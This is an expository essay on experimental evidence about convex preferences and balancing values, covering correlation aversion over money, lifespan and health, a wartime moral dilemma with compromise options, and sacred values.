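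In *Revealed Convex Preference*, Quah and Tang (2026) turn this reasoning into a test for any finite set of choices. In their example with three curved budgets, each chosen bundle was unavailable in the other two, so an increasing ranking can explain the choices. But the line between two of the chosen bundles passes through the inside of both budgets they were chosen from. Some mixture of the two is therefore worse than either, which rules out convexity. The test needs at most one round of checks per observation, so it is easy to apply to experiments with dozens of choices.

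Castillo and Freer had already run an experiment with curved budgets. Its participants traded off pay against free time, which is closer to the job example than dividing money is. They offered 65 students at Texas A&M University 20 menus of contracts, and each contract specified between one and ten data-entry tasks and pay from $3 to about $27. Each student had to complete one of the contracts they had chosen by typing in tables from the 1876 Peruvian census without errors. Pay did not rise in a straight line with the number of tasks, so the menus could distinguish convex preferences from others.

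Castillo and Freer found support for some fixed ranking in 77% of the students, meaning that they could reject random choice at the 5% level. The stricter test could have rejected convex preferences, but it supported them for 82% of this group. Some of the remaining 18% may prefer either a lot of work or very little to something in between, although a few careless choices could also make someone fail the stricter test. Eleven of the 65 students chose the same number of tasks every time. Some ranking can always explain that pattern, so the 77% probably overstates how much the experiment revealed.

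### Paying for equality

People can have convex preferences without being willing to waste anything for the sake of balance. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits's *Pareto Damaging Behaviors* (2005) used step-shaped budgets to test whether people would. A person might be able to choose anything up to 80 tokens for themselves and 20 for a stranger, or anything up to 30 for themselves and 70 for the stranger, but not a mixture such as 55 and 45. Choosing (50, 20) instead of (80, 20) would narrow the gap, but the person would lose 30 tokens and the stranger would gain none.

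After excluding five people who often wasted tokens on both sides, the researchers had 2,636 choices by 53 people. In 69% of these, the person took the most they could for themselves and gave the stranger as much as that allowed. In 2%, they took the efficient option that favoured the stranger. In the other 29%, they wasted tokens that one of the two could have had without the other losing any. Nearly three-quarters of these wasteful choices reduced the stranger's payoff, and most of those widened the gap between the two payoffs. People sacrificed their own tokens to narrow the gap in less than a tenth of all choices.

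Andreoni and Miller asked a similar question of the 34 students in their last session. The students could not change the division of tokens but could set each token's value anywhere from zero to ten cents. A student with 10 tokens facing a recipient with 130 could choose ten cents, for payoffs of $1 and $13, or a lower value such as six cents, for payoffs of 60 cents and $7.80. Students chose the full ten cents in 88% of cases. Of the 21 reductions, 15 came when the recipient had more tokens and four when the student did. People who disliked inequality for its own sake should have reduced the value about as often in both positions, so many of the reductions look like envy.

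When people divide money that is partly their own, their choices can reflect both how much they want to keep and how they trade off payoffs between people. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), the published version of *Individual Preferences for Giving*, separated the two by adding budgets for three people, which show how someone trades off the payoffs of two others. Studies that ask impartial outsiders to judge remove the chooser's own payoff.

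## Gambles over two dimensions at once

Suppose someone has €240,000 and 40 more years to live, and must choose between two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings €20,000 and tails brings nine more years. In the second, heads brings both the money and the years, and tails brings neither. Each toss gives an even chance of the money and an even chance of the years. The tosses differ only in whether the two gains come together, so a dislike of risky money or of a risky lifespan can't by itself explain a preference for either toss.

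Eeckhoudt and colleagues build all their gambles this way. Economists call the method risk apportionment because the person decides how to apportion fixed gains or losses between two equally likely outcomes. Someone who takes the first toss, which gives one good or the other instead of both or neither, makes the correlation-averse choice.

Under expected utility, with money in thousands of euros, a person prefers the first toss when

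u(260, 40) + u(240, 49) > u(260, 49) + u(240, 40)

Moving two terms across gives

u(260, 40) − u(240, 40) > u(260, 49) − u(240, 49)

The left side is what the extra €20,000 is worth to someone with 40 years to live, and the right side is what it is worth to someone with 49. The person therefore values the money less when they also have the extra years. This is the negative cross-derivative described earlier, though a single choice shows only that the derivative is negative on average over the range between the four outcomes. The method's main attraction is that the choice itself is informative even if people don't maximise expected utility.

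Correlation aversion differs from a taste for balance. Someone who wanted money and years to stay balanced would take the second toss, which raises both or neither.

### Gains and losses of money and years

Attema and colleagues gave 98 students at Erasmus University Rotterdam this choice and 68 others. The students imagined starting with €240,000 and 40 years to live. The 40 years were 15 to 20 fewer than they could really expect, which left room for gains. All stakes were hypothetical. Not counting repeats, six of the questions tested attitudes to correlation.

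| At stake | Chose one or the other | Chose both or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining €20,000 and 9 years | 74% | 26% |
| Gaining €44,000 and 7 years | 76% | 24% |
| Gaining €32,000 and 5 years | 81% | 19% |
| Losing €30,000 and 1 year | 30% | 70% |
| Losing €6,000 and 3 years | 36% | 64% |
| Losing €18,000 and 5 years | 32% | 68% |

Overall, 77% of choices about gains were correlation averse, and 68% of choices about losses were correlation seeking. Careless answers can't explain this reversal, because they would pull both figures towards 50%. The students were also fairly consistent, giving the same answer to 77% of the questions that came up twice.

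Most individuals fit the overall pattern. For gains, 77 of the 98 students were correlation averse in at least two of the three choices, and for losses 70 were correlation seeking. Fifty-three showed both patterns. We would expect about 55 if the two attitudes were unrelated, so students' choices about gains seem to be largely unrelated to their choices about losses.

A plausible explanation is that the students compared each outcome with where they started. With gains, "one or the other" guarantees an improvement. With losses, it guarantees a loss, while "both or neither" leaves an even chance of losing nothing. Someone could choose this way without any view about whether money matters more in a long life or a short one.

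The single-dimension results partly support this explanation. Students who avoided risk when only money or only years were at stake were more likely to be correlation averse for gains, and those who sought risk when they could lose only one good were more likely to be correlation seeking for losses. But the students as a group were close to risk neutral for losses on one dimension, with 43% to 53% of choices risk averse, so ordinary risk seeking can't account for all of the 68%.

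Attema and colleagues call the reversal striking and acknowledge that their design may have produced it. They suggest that researchers who want to know what people ought to choose should describe final outcomes instead of gains and losses.

### What a single concave rule can fit

Suppose a person maximises the expected value of money, in thousands of euros, multiplied by years. In the first gamble in the table, "both or neither" gives 260 × 49 = 12,740 or 240 × 40 = 9,600, an average of 11,170. "One or the other" gives 10,400 or 11,760, an average of 11,080. The product therefore predicts "both or neither", which only about a quarter of the students chose. When the possible losses are €30,000 and one year, the averages are 8,895 for "both or neither" and 8,880 for "one or the other", so the product predicts the majority's choice.

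Taking the square root of the product, or any other positive power, doesn't produce correlation aversion, because money would still be worth more to someone with more years. The same is true of the family of rules described at the start, for any exponent r below 1, if V itself is the utility. When r is ½, for example, a person who maximises the expected value of V is correlation seeking, while one who maximises the expected sum of square roots is indifferent to correlation, even though both rank sure outcomes identically. Correlation aversion requires a transform of the product that is more concave than a logarithm.

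| What the person maximises on average | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Both or neither | Both or neither |
| Logarithm of the product | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| −1 ÷ product | One or the other | One or the other |
| Majority choice in the experiment | One or the other | Both or neither |

All three utilities have convex indifference curves, but none fits both columns. The experiment is evidence against predicting people's choices by averaging any of these formulas over uncertain outcomes, but not against ranking sure outcomes by a product.

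A fixed rule could fit both columns if its cross-derivative changed sign. Eeckhoudt and colleagues give the example xy − ½x²y², with both goods on a scale from 0 to 1. This utility rises with xy, so it ranks sure outcomes exactly as the Nash product does, but it is correlation averse when xy is above ½ and correlation seeking when it is below ½. Someone with this utility who started at (0.7, 0.7), where xy is 0.49, and faced changes of 0.1 on each dimension would choose as most of the students did for both gains and losses.

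Such a change of sign is plausible. Eeckhoudt and colleagues cite a 1990 study of workplace injuries by Viscusi and Evans, which found that extra money was worth more to people in good health. A year later, Evans and Viscusi looked only at minor injuries and almost always found the opposite. Perhaps a minor injury mostly creates costs that money can cover, while a serious one limits how people can enjoy their money.

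If the students followed a fixed rule, it would be a coincidence that their attitudes changed at exactly the endowment the experimenters had picked. To test this, an experimenter could tell another group that they have €260,000 and 49 years, and then offer them gambles in which they lose €20,000, nine years, both or neither. The final outcomes would be the same as in the first gamble on gains, so anyone with a fixed rule would make the same choice. If most people chose "both or neither" instead, no rule defined on final outcomes could fit, whether concave or not.

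Earlier experiments with money alone did hold final outcomes constant like this and found similar attitudes under both descriptions. Attema and colleagues suspect that people in those experiments did not really think of the outcomes as losses. Until someone settles this for two dimensions, anyone fitting a concave rule to gambles has to choose the starting point first, and that choice could determine whether the fitted rule is correlation averse.

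### Income at two dates

Experimenters can't give people extra years of life, but they can pay them money on two dates and treat each date as a dimension. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, did this with 413 people chosen to represent Danish adults. One option paid a large amount on one date and a small amount on the other. The other option paid either the large amount on both dates or the small amount on both. Each person made 40 such choices and had a one-in-ten chance of being paid for one of them.

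Andersen and colleagues also gave people separate tasks to measure their risk aversion and impatience, and then estimated both traits together with correlation aversion. People were correlation averse in general, and the model predicted neutrality or correlation seeking for only about 5% of them. In one case, people faced an even chance of 3,850 kroner at both dates or 100 kroner at both. The estimates imply that a typical person would give up 1,522 kroner of the expected total to remove this risk. Ordinary risk aversion accounts for 910 kroner of this and correlation aversion for the other 612. These figures depend on the formulas chosen for utility, which are needed to measure the strength of the attitude as well as its direction.

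Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, measured the strength of correlation aversion without such formulas. Their 256 students chose between various sums of money today and a gamble that paid either €5 or €10 on each of two dates. The two payments were always the same in one version of the gamble, always different in another, and independent in a third. The students made these choices for each version, and one decision was carried out with real money.

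On average, students valued the version with different payments more than the one with equal payments, by 6% to 8% of the value of the independent version. But their preferences varied a lot. Depending on the measure, Rohde and Yu classified 34% to 38% of students as neutral and 12% to 17% as correlation seeking. In *Experiments on bivariate risk preferences*, Ebert and van de Kuilen (2015) had already studied gambles over money and waiting time, and over one's own money and someone else's. Rohde and Yu report that in a 2019 paper by Ebert and van de Kuilen, people made the correlation-averse choice an average of 1.92 times out of three. Those people had no option to say they were indifferent, which may have made aversion look more common.

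Rohde and Yu also found that most students' choices violated expected utility. The independent version gives each of the four combinations of €5 and €10 a 25% chance, which is the same as an even chance of playing either of the other two versions. Its expected utility must therefore be halfway between theirs, so someone who prefers different payments to independent ones must also prefer independent payments to equal ones. For each pair of dates, between 58% and 68% of students broke this rule.

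Some of these violations are probably measurement error. If a student happened to overstate the value of the independent version, they would seem more averse to equal payments and less attracted to different ones. Such errors would make the two measures negatively correlated, and their rank correlations were between −0.34 and −0.44. The true share of violators could therefore be a good deal lower, but the violations are still a reason not to rely on a single utility function to describe each person.

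A more basic concern is that money at two dates may not be two dimensions, because people who can save or borrow may just add up the payments. The version with different payments always totals €15, while the version with equal payments totals €10 or €20, so anyone who dislikes risk to their total income will prefer the first. Rohde and Yu got similar results when the payments were 23 weeks apart, which makes it less likely that people were just adding them up. Even so, aversion to getting two low payments is fairly weak evidence about how people would combine health with freedom.

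### Different goods with something at stake

Andersen and colleagues describe an older experiment that comes closer, in which the psychologist Detlof von Winterfeldt asked 18 people in 1980 about gambles over petrol and minced beef. One gamble might offer an even chance of getting both 16 gallons of petrol and 10 pounds of beef or getting nothing, and another an even chance of getting just the petrol or just the beef. Von Winterfeldt asked for preferences in three ways, and only the last, which asked for cash values, seems to have had real consequences. All but two people each clearly preferred one kind of gamble, and their preferences appeared unrelated to their attitudes to risk with a single good. The sample is tiny, and people can buy petrol and beef, so the gambles might again have been partly about money. But the result is hard to attribute to the way Attema and colleagues described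 their gains.

*Are risks over multiple attributes traded off?* (Gangadharan, Harrison and Leroux, 2019) studied donations to risky projects with several desirable outcomes, in collaboration with an aid organisation. Donors were generally correlation averse and treated the outcomes as substitutes, whereas experts and aid agencies tend to emphasise that such outcomes are complements. An agency that holds this view has reason to concentrate its successes in the same place, while its donors would rather spread them out. Donors were also much less risk averse with their own money than with someone else's, so the strength of these attitudes may depend on whose money is at stake.

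Using hypothetical stakes may affect the direction of the results less than one might expect. Attema and colleagues cite a study of a representative Dutch sample that found no difference in several attitudes to risk between real and hypothetical payoffs. But that study used money, and nobody can check whether its finding holds for years of life.

Predicting behaviour outside the laboratory is harder. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk preferences and field behavior*, argue that one reason measures of risk aversion often predict real behaviour poorly is that they leave out prudence, the tendency to prefer taking an extra risk when one is better off. People also rarely face two risks as a single coin toss. More often, they decide about one risk while another, such as illness, remains in the background. Xie, Wu and Zou (2026), in *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities*,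 derive conditions under which someone averse to the first risk stays averse when the second is present. These conditions depend on how the two risks are correlated, so choices between isolated gambles may not predict choices made when another risk is present.

### Length and quality of life

Health economists often measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which multiply the length of a life by its quality. Ten years at 60% of full health count as six QALYs. A more general version of this model multiplies a value for quality by a value for length.

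In *Multivariate risk preferences in the QALY model*, Attema, Frasch and L'Haridon (2020) tested 121 students' attitudes to correlation between length and quality of life, using hypothetical stakes. One question offered a choice between an even chance of living 40 years at 40% of full health or 30 years at 60%, and an even chance of living 40 years at 60% or 30 years at 40%. About 90% of choices on questions like this were correlation seeking, meaning that they favoured the gamble that combined the longer life with the better health, and 116 of the 121 students were mostly correlation seeking. Yet when the gamble was over one dimension alone, the students made the risk-averse choice 66% of the time for quality and 74% for length.

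This is consistent with multiplying years of life by quality of life. The first gamble gives 16 or 18 QALYs, an average of 17, while the second gives 24 or 12, an average of 18. Older studies of chronic illness found the same pattern, in which people preferred a gamble between a long, painless life and a short, painful one to a gamble between a long, painful life and a short, painless one. Extra years give a person more time to enjoy good health, but also more time to endure bad health. Some patients in earlier research regarded more time in very poor health as a harm.

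The effect is much stronger than any in the experiments on money, but it may not tell us much about values in general. Quality of life is a rate, so multiplying it by length of life gives a total amount of healthy life, just as multiplying a wage by hours worked gives earnings. Health and freedom, for example, are not related in this way.

The students may also have seen every outcome as a loss, which would have encouraged correlation seeking. On average they rated their current health at 83 out of 100, and none of the questions about correlation offered more than 60% of full health. Repeating the experiment with outcomes better than people's current lives would be difficult, since few 20-year-olds have much to gain.

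A second task tested the multiplicative model more directly. If utility is quality times length, people's attitude to a gamble on quality shouldn't depend on how long they will live, which is Keeney's condition of utility independence. Students chose how intensively to treat an illness when stronger treatment could bring either larger benefits or worse side effects. On average they chose 64% of the maximum intensity with 20 years to live, 63% with 30 and 62% with 40, a difference well within what chance could produce. This is weak support for the model, because only 41% of students gave exactly the same answer when asked one of these questions again.

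Multiplication can also combine different aspects of health. The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 covers eight attributes, including vision, mobility and pain. Its developers fitted a multiplicative formula to the judgements of people in Hamilton, Ontario:

score = 1.371 × (b₁ × b₂ × … × b₈) − 0.371

Each b is 1 when the person has no problem with that attribute and lower when they do. Perfect health scores 1 and death scores 0. The value of b is 0.61 for blindness and 0.55 for the worst level of pain, so an otherwise healthy person scores 0.47 if blind, 0.38 if in that much pain and 0.09 if both.

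An even chance of one problem or the other is therefore worth 0.42, and an even chance of both or neither is worth 0.54. The index is correlation seeking, like most of the students who faced losses of money and years. Blindness lowers a healthy person's score by 0.53 but lowers the score of someone already in severe pain by only 0.29. Simply adding up the scores would therefore favour the person who is already better off, as with the Human Development Index.

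## Moral dilemmas that allow middle answers

In most of the gambles, people chose for themselves. People answering moral dilemmas usually judge what should happen to others, so their answers don't depend on how much they want to keep. In the best-known example, the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone sacrifices a bystander to stop it.

The trolley problem can't reveal a preference for balance, because it has no balanced option. Suppose we count the lives saved in each group, so that sparing the bystander scores (1, 0) and saving the workers scores (0, 5). The sum is higher for saving the workers, and so is the sum of square roots, by 2.2 to 1. The product is zero for both. Whichever option they choose, someone with a strong preference for balance will look as if they care about only one group.

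*Robots in the moral loop* points out that yes-or-no dilemmas in general don't reveal finer trade-offs. The usual wording is also one-sided. According to *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions*, it describes sacrificing the stranger to save the workers but not the reverse, and asks only whether it is appropriate to act.

### The war dilemma

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) presents a dilemma that allows middle answers. Country A is certain to win a war that the rulers of country B started against the will of B's civilians. Country A can fight B's army, bomb B's cities or do some of each. The more civilians the bombing kills, the sooner B surrenders and the fewer soldiers die. The soldiers are conscripts, and about half of the soldiers who die come from each side. The participant is a citizen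 of neither country.

In one scenario used by Guzmán and colleagues, 6 million soldiers will die if country A doesn't bomb any cities, and 4 million civilians will die if it relies on bombing alone. Participants could choose either of these options or one of three combinations, such as one in which 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers die. The researchers asked them to pick the option that felt morally right.

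The 21 scenarios put between 2 and 7 million soldiers at risk. Each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers, so killing the most civilians always meant the fewest deaths overall. Six scenarios offered only the two extremes, and the other 15 also offered one to five middle options.

The participants were 1,745 American adults recruited online in 2016. Each went through all 21 scenarios twice, once with the description above and once with a version in which either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

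Across the two versions, 71% of participants chose a middle option at least once, 21% chose the same extreme every time, and the rest switched between extremes. Participants who ever compromised chose a middle option 58% of the time when one was available. Stray clicks can't explain these choices, because 85% of the people who compromised in a given version did so at least three times.

The 58% figure is weaker evidence of a preference for balance than it looks. Many of the menus were long and consisted mostly of middle options, so someone choosing at random would take a middle option half the time. Across the whole sample, including people who never compromised, the middle options got at most about 41% of the choices. Any evidence of a preference for balance therefore has to come from the consistency of the answers.

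Guzmán and colleagues tested this with GARP, which a participant could violate up to 152 times in each version. The table shows the results for the version in which neither group was willing, along with results for four kinds of simulated participant.

| Who answered | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
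| Simulated: random answers | About 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: each answer copied from a randomly chosen participant | About 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent answers with one random mistake | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: extreme answers with compromises added at random | 39% | 62% | 3 |

People who always choose the same extreme pass automatically, so only the second row matters. The participants who compromised were more consistent than simulated people who made a single mistake. Excluding anyone who failed an attention or comprehension check probably raised the figures a little, but it can't explain a gap this large.

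Answers also changed sensibly between versions. When civilians had supported the war or soldiers had volunteered, 69% of participants never spared more of that group than when its members were unwilling.

### The rightness function

Guzmán and colleagues explain these results with a "rightness function", which scores every conceivable outcome by how right it feels. They propose that the mind unconsciously builds this function for each dilemma and then picks the available outcome with the highest score. Leda Cosmides, one of the researchers, suggests in a UC Santa Barbara article that natural selection may have favoured this ability because partly meeting two duties often served people better than neglecting one, though the experiment doesn't test this.

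To estimate the function, they fitted a formula from the family described at the start to participants' average answers. The exponent r came out between 0.47 and 0.50 in all three versions, which makes the formula almost exactly a square-root rule:

rightness = √(w × civilians spared) + √((1 − w) × soldiers saved)

The weight w on civilians was 0.61 when neither group was willing, 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. With w at 0.61 and lives in millions, the five options in the scenario above score as follows.

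| Civilians killed | Soldiers killed | Total killed | Rightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 million | 6 million | 1.56 |
| 1 million | 5 million | 6 million | 1.98 |
| 2 million | 3 million | 5 million | 2.19 |
| 3 million | 2 million | 5 million | 2.03 |
| 4 million | 0 | 4 million | 1.53 |

Under the square-root rule, the middle option scores highest, and the two extremes score about the same even though 2 million more people die in one of them. The same rule favored the lopsided job in the opening example, where the lowest score was 35 out of 100. Here each extreme saves nobody in one group, and the square root rises fastest at zero. People's answers to the war dilemma may therefore be better evidence of how they feel about abandoning a group completely than of how they feel about milder imbalances.

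Unequal weights explain only part of the preference for the middle. When the civilians had supported the war, the formula gave the two groups almost equal weight, yet it still implies about 4.8 million deaths in this scenario, when 4 million was possible. Someone who cared only about how many people survive would not accept 800,000 extra deaths to spread the losses between civilians and soldiers. It would also be strange for the fourth million civilians to matter less than the first. The pattern makes more sense if people are balancing two principles, such as not bombing civilians and saving as many people as possible.

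The fitted formula describes average answers, so it can't show that any individual balances. Similar averages could arise if nobody compromised and each person switched from sparing all the civilians to saving all the soldiers once each civilian death saved enough soldiers. If 49% of people switched at 1.5 or fewer soldiers saved per civilian death, 69% at 3.5 or fewer and 81% at 7 or fewer, their average answers at those three rates would match the formula's. The evidence for balancing therefore comes from the individuals who compromised, and the formula doesn't measure how curved a typical person's preferences are.

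The weights probably also differ between people. According to PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026), a team led by Julia Elad-Strenger ran a series of experimental surveys on whether people on the right tolerate more civilian deaths than people on the left. Such a difference would be in how much weight people give to civilian lives, which is separate from whether they like a mixture.

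### Greene's objection

Guzmán and colleagues presented their results as evidence against the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory of moral judgement. In the theory, as described in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a slow, effortful process typically favours the option with the best consequences, while a fast emotional process typically opposes it. In 2012 Fiery Cushman and Greene suggested that the emotional process produces absolute demands that people can't weigh against other aims. They called this idea speculative and asked for a test.

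If the demand is absolute, nobody should want to bomb only some of the civilians, because doing so breaks the prohibition on killing them and still doesn't save the most lives. The war dilemma is a fair test of this prediction, which failed for most participants.

Greene replied in a letter, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment …* (2023), that the theory does not deny that people can compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, say he relied on a 2014 paper about "integrative moral judgment", in which people combine their aversion to an act with their view of its benefits. Greene had earlier described moral judgement in similar terms in a talk summarised in APS's *Convention Coverage*, as a combination of systems that aren't specific to morality.

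Cosmides and colleagues answer that the 2014 paper tested only extreme options and doesn't specify when people should compromise or how many civilians should die. They mainly argue that no version of the theory explains why people who compromise do so consistently.

They are right that the integrative version is too vague to predict the results, but it could easily be made more precise. If people combined aversion and benefits by a fixed concave formula, they would compromise and also pass GARP, and the formula would in effect be a rightness function. The two sides would then disagree about which mental processes supply the inputs, a question that matters less for whether people like balance. Greene has since written in *Dual process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* that the dual-process theory needs revision.

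### Could the menu produce the middle answers?

Every scenario showed both extremes, and the instructions mentioned that country A could combine the two strategies. Someone who wasn't sure what was right might have taken this as a hint and chosen something in the middle. Moral judgements can be influenced in this way. As we have already seen, people's verdicts on a killing depended on which other verdicts were on the list.

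Guzmán and colleagues argue that no inflexible rule can produce compromises that respect GARP, and that conscious reasoning can't either, because a person would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. But a simple rule can do it without any memory of earlier choices. The rule is to take the middle option on the list, or the one that kills fewer civilians if there are two middle options, and to spare the civilians if there are only two options. Someone who followed it would compromise in all 15 scenarios that allow it and would never violate GARP, for the same reason that the choices of people who divide tokens at the midpoint look the same as maximising a product. None of the simulated participants followed a rule like this.

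Other results do count against the idea that participants followed a rule of always picking the middle option. The menus were identical in both versions of the war, so anyone using that rule would have given the same answers twice. But 78% of participants changed at least one answer, and 21% chose the same extreme throughout, which leaves only about 1% who could have followed the rule strictly in both versions. The average share of soldiers saved also rose with the number of soldiers saved per civilian, whereas someone following the rule would save about half the soldiers whatever that number was.

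A weaker pull towards the middle is much harder to exclude. Suppose someone adds up weighted lives, and so would choose an extreme, but always moves their answer halfway towards the middle of the list. If every point between the extremes were available, this person would also pass GARP, respond to the number of soldiers saved and change their answers when the soldiers were volunteers. Consistent answers rule out random compromising, but they don't show whether people prefer balance or have a steady bias of this kind.

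Changing the set of options could help distinguish between these two explanations. In the scenario with five options, an experimenter could remove the two that kill the fewest civilians. The option with 2 million civilian and 3 million soldier deaths would then be at one end of the list. People who had chosen it would choose it again if they were using a fixed rightness function, but would tend to move to 3 million civilian and 2 million soldier deaths if they were drawn to the middle. No experiment of this kind seems to have appeared by late 2026, nor any independent replication of the original.

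### Trade-offs that people refuse

The war dilemma gives people an exact exchange rate between lives. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* objects that real situations have no such explicit system, and that people who see a decision as a moral one generally avoid making trade-offs. If so, the experiment shows what people do when someone else sets up the trade-off, which may differ from what they would do unprompted.

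The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied cases in which people refuse to make any trade-off. A sacred value is one that people treat as beyond comparison with ordinary goods, especially money. *Omission and Compromise* lists human life, rights and health as examples, and notes that sacred values don't have to be religious. Tetlock calls an exchange between a sacred value and an ordinary one a taboo trade-off.

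In an experiment that Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or use the money for the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of the administrator for deliberating a long time, even if he decided to save the boy. When the choice was between the lives of two sick children, they thought better of him for deliberating. Tetlock calls this second kind of choice, between two sacred values, a tragic trade-off.

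The war dilemma sets lives against lives, so it is closer to a tragic trade-off than to a taboo one. People could compromise between civilians' and soldiers' lives and still be outraged by a compromise between lives and money. The war dilemma is therefore limited evidence about trade-offs between health and wealth, or between freedom and income.

It isn't clear how absolute these refusals are. The hospital's other needs presumably included equipment and staff that would save other patients, so the choice was partly between lives, but the description drew attention to the money. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that people who called a value absolute often allowed exceptions after thinking of counterexamples, or when the harm was small or unlikely. Some people may refuse to discuss a trade-off that they would accept in practice.

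Brain imaging offers some support for treating sacred values as rules. *The price of your soul* argues that people process them in terms of right and wrong instead of costs and benefits. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, describes two studies in which people showed less activity in certain frontal brain areas when they expressed willingness to fight and die for sacred values than for other values. However, the studies recruited people for their extreme views, so the results may not apply to most people's views about health or fairness.

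Tetlock's 1986 value pluralism model predicts when people will compromise between values. Weighing two important values is difficult and unpleasant, so people avoid it if they can. If one value matters much more to them, they play down the other. They look for ways to combine the two only when both matter a great deal and about equally. Tetlock tested this by asking people to rank their values and write about policies that set some of those values against each other. People who ranked the conflicting values close together wrote more complex answers, which recognised both sides and tried to connect them.

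A concave rule makes a different prediction when the weights are unequal. In the earlier example of dividing 100 hours, someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 still gave six hours to the lesser value. A person who behaves as Tetlock describes might give it none and deny losing anything. His experiment can't show how common this is, because writing a complex answer isn't the same as choosing a balanced outcome.

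### Equality and efficiency

In a 1993 study of a conflict between two social values, Gregory Mitchell, Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge imaginary societies that differed in average income, how equally income was distributed and how closely it reflected effort. When income had little to do with effort, people tended to favour the society in which the poorest were best off. When income depended more on effort, they put more weight on average income but still resisted letting people fall below the poverty line.

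This looks more like a preference for balance between values than the results of most of the consumer experiments do. But the rate at which people traded equality against efficiency depended on whether the rich had earned their money, just as the weight they gave soldiers' lives depended on whether the soldiers had volunteered. A rule with fixed weights could not represent this, however concave it was.

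If a score applies a concave rule to each person's income, adding equality as a separate value risks counting it twice. The concave rule already favours equal incomes, because an extra dollar raises the score more when it goes to a poorer person.

### Prohibitions, priorities and minimum levels

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) contrasts the weighing model of Guzmán and colleagues with theories in which some values act as vetoes or take strict priority. Some of these theories are easier to reconcile with a concave rule than others. The table applies three rules to three of the outcomes in the war dilemma, with lives in millions.

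| Rule | 4 civilians spared, 0 soldiers saved | 2 civilians, 3 soldiers | 0 civilians, 6 soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted square roots | 1.56 | 2.19 | 1.53 |
| Strict priority for civilians | Best | Second | Worst |
| Survivors, minus 2.5 if any civilians die | 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

In the last row, the person applies a fixed penalty for killing any civilians, however many. Once the bombing has started, that penalty already applies, so the person may as well save the most lives, which makes the middle outcome the worst of the three. No concave rule can give this ranking, because the middle outcome is an exact mixture of the two extremes and a concave rule must score it at least as high as the lower-scoring extreme.

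Strict priority means sparing as many civilians as possible and considering soldiers only to break ties. *MoralityGym* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, uses moral rules of this form. For a surgeon who could kill one healthy man to save five patients, it ranks avoiding intentional killing above saving many. Such a ranking doesn't favour extremes over mixtures, since the middle outcome comes second. But it is hard to express as a smooth formula, because no number of soldiers spared can make up for the loss of one civilian, and a smooth formula always has a finite exchange rate when there is a positive amount of each good.

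Raising the weight on civilians doesn't solve this. With a weight of 0.9, the best choice under the square-root rule would still be to kill about 570,000 of the 4 million civilians to save about 860,000 soldiers, if every combination were available. The rule gives the most weight to the first gains on a neglected value, so if obeying a prohibition means saving no soldiers, breaking it a little always scores higher. This is attractive when the neglected value is something like free time, but it is a serious flaw if the prohibition is absolute.

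The war dilemma can't show how many people hold such absolute views. A person who values one civilian as much as eight soldiers, and adds up the results, would spare every civilian in all 21 scenarios, because a civilian death never saved more than seven soldiers. An experimenter would need to test much higher rates, such as a thousand soldiers per civilian, to distinguish this person from someone who would never agree to the bombing.

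Minimum levels, like the poverty line in the study by Mitchell and colleagues, are easier to combine with a concave rule. If two outcomes both keep everyone above the line, so does any mixture of them. A person can therefore reject everything below the line and use a concave rule to balance the rest. In the war dilemma, someone who followed the fitted formula but refused to let more than 1 million civilians die would choose 1 million civilian and 5 million soldier deaths instead of 2 million and 3 million. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) treats compromise in a similar way. It asks language models for a third option in two-sided dilemmas and requires each answer to state a condition, a threshold or a priority instead of vaguely promising to balance both sides.

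## Compromises between groups of people

The war dilemma divided losses between two groups. For *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), Moore, Choi and Levine wrote a set of choices affecting three groups, in which adding up the benefits and multiplying them often give different answers. They knew of only one earlier experiment that compared the two rules, and their study is the most direct test so far of whether people's judgements match the Nash product.

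### Three proposals for three groups

Participants imagined that their local health department wanted advice on three proposals, each affecting three groups of 33 people. Depending on the version, the proposals shortened waits for appointments, shortened journeys, made visits cheaper or lengthened lives. In the main set of scenarios, each group gained 1, 51 or 101 days, minutes, dollars or years. Participants picked the proposal they thought was the "best compromise".

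Suppose one proposal gives every group 51, and another gives one group 1 and the other two 101.

| Rule | (51, 51, 51) | (1, 101, 101) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 153 | 203 |
| Sum of square roots | 21.4 | 21.1 |
| Product | 132,651 | 10,201 |
| Minimum | 51 | 1 |

Moore and colleagues recruited American adults online and kept only the one in five or so who passed a 13-question test on reading charts. They then assigned 102 people to each of four groups. One group saw only the numbers. The other three also saw a bar chart whose area represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume represented the product, or both charts. The last column of the table covers control scenarios, in which the two rules favoured the same proposal.

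| Charts | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the proposal both rules favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) | 56 of 132 (42%) |
| Area | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) | 97 of 132 (73%) |
| Volume | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 of 216 (18%) | 85 of 132 (64%) |
| Both | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 of 216 (11%) | 100 of 132 (76%) |

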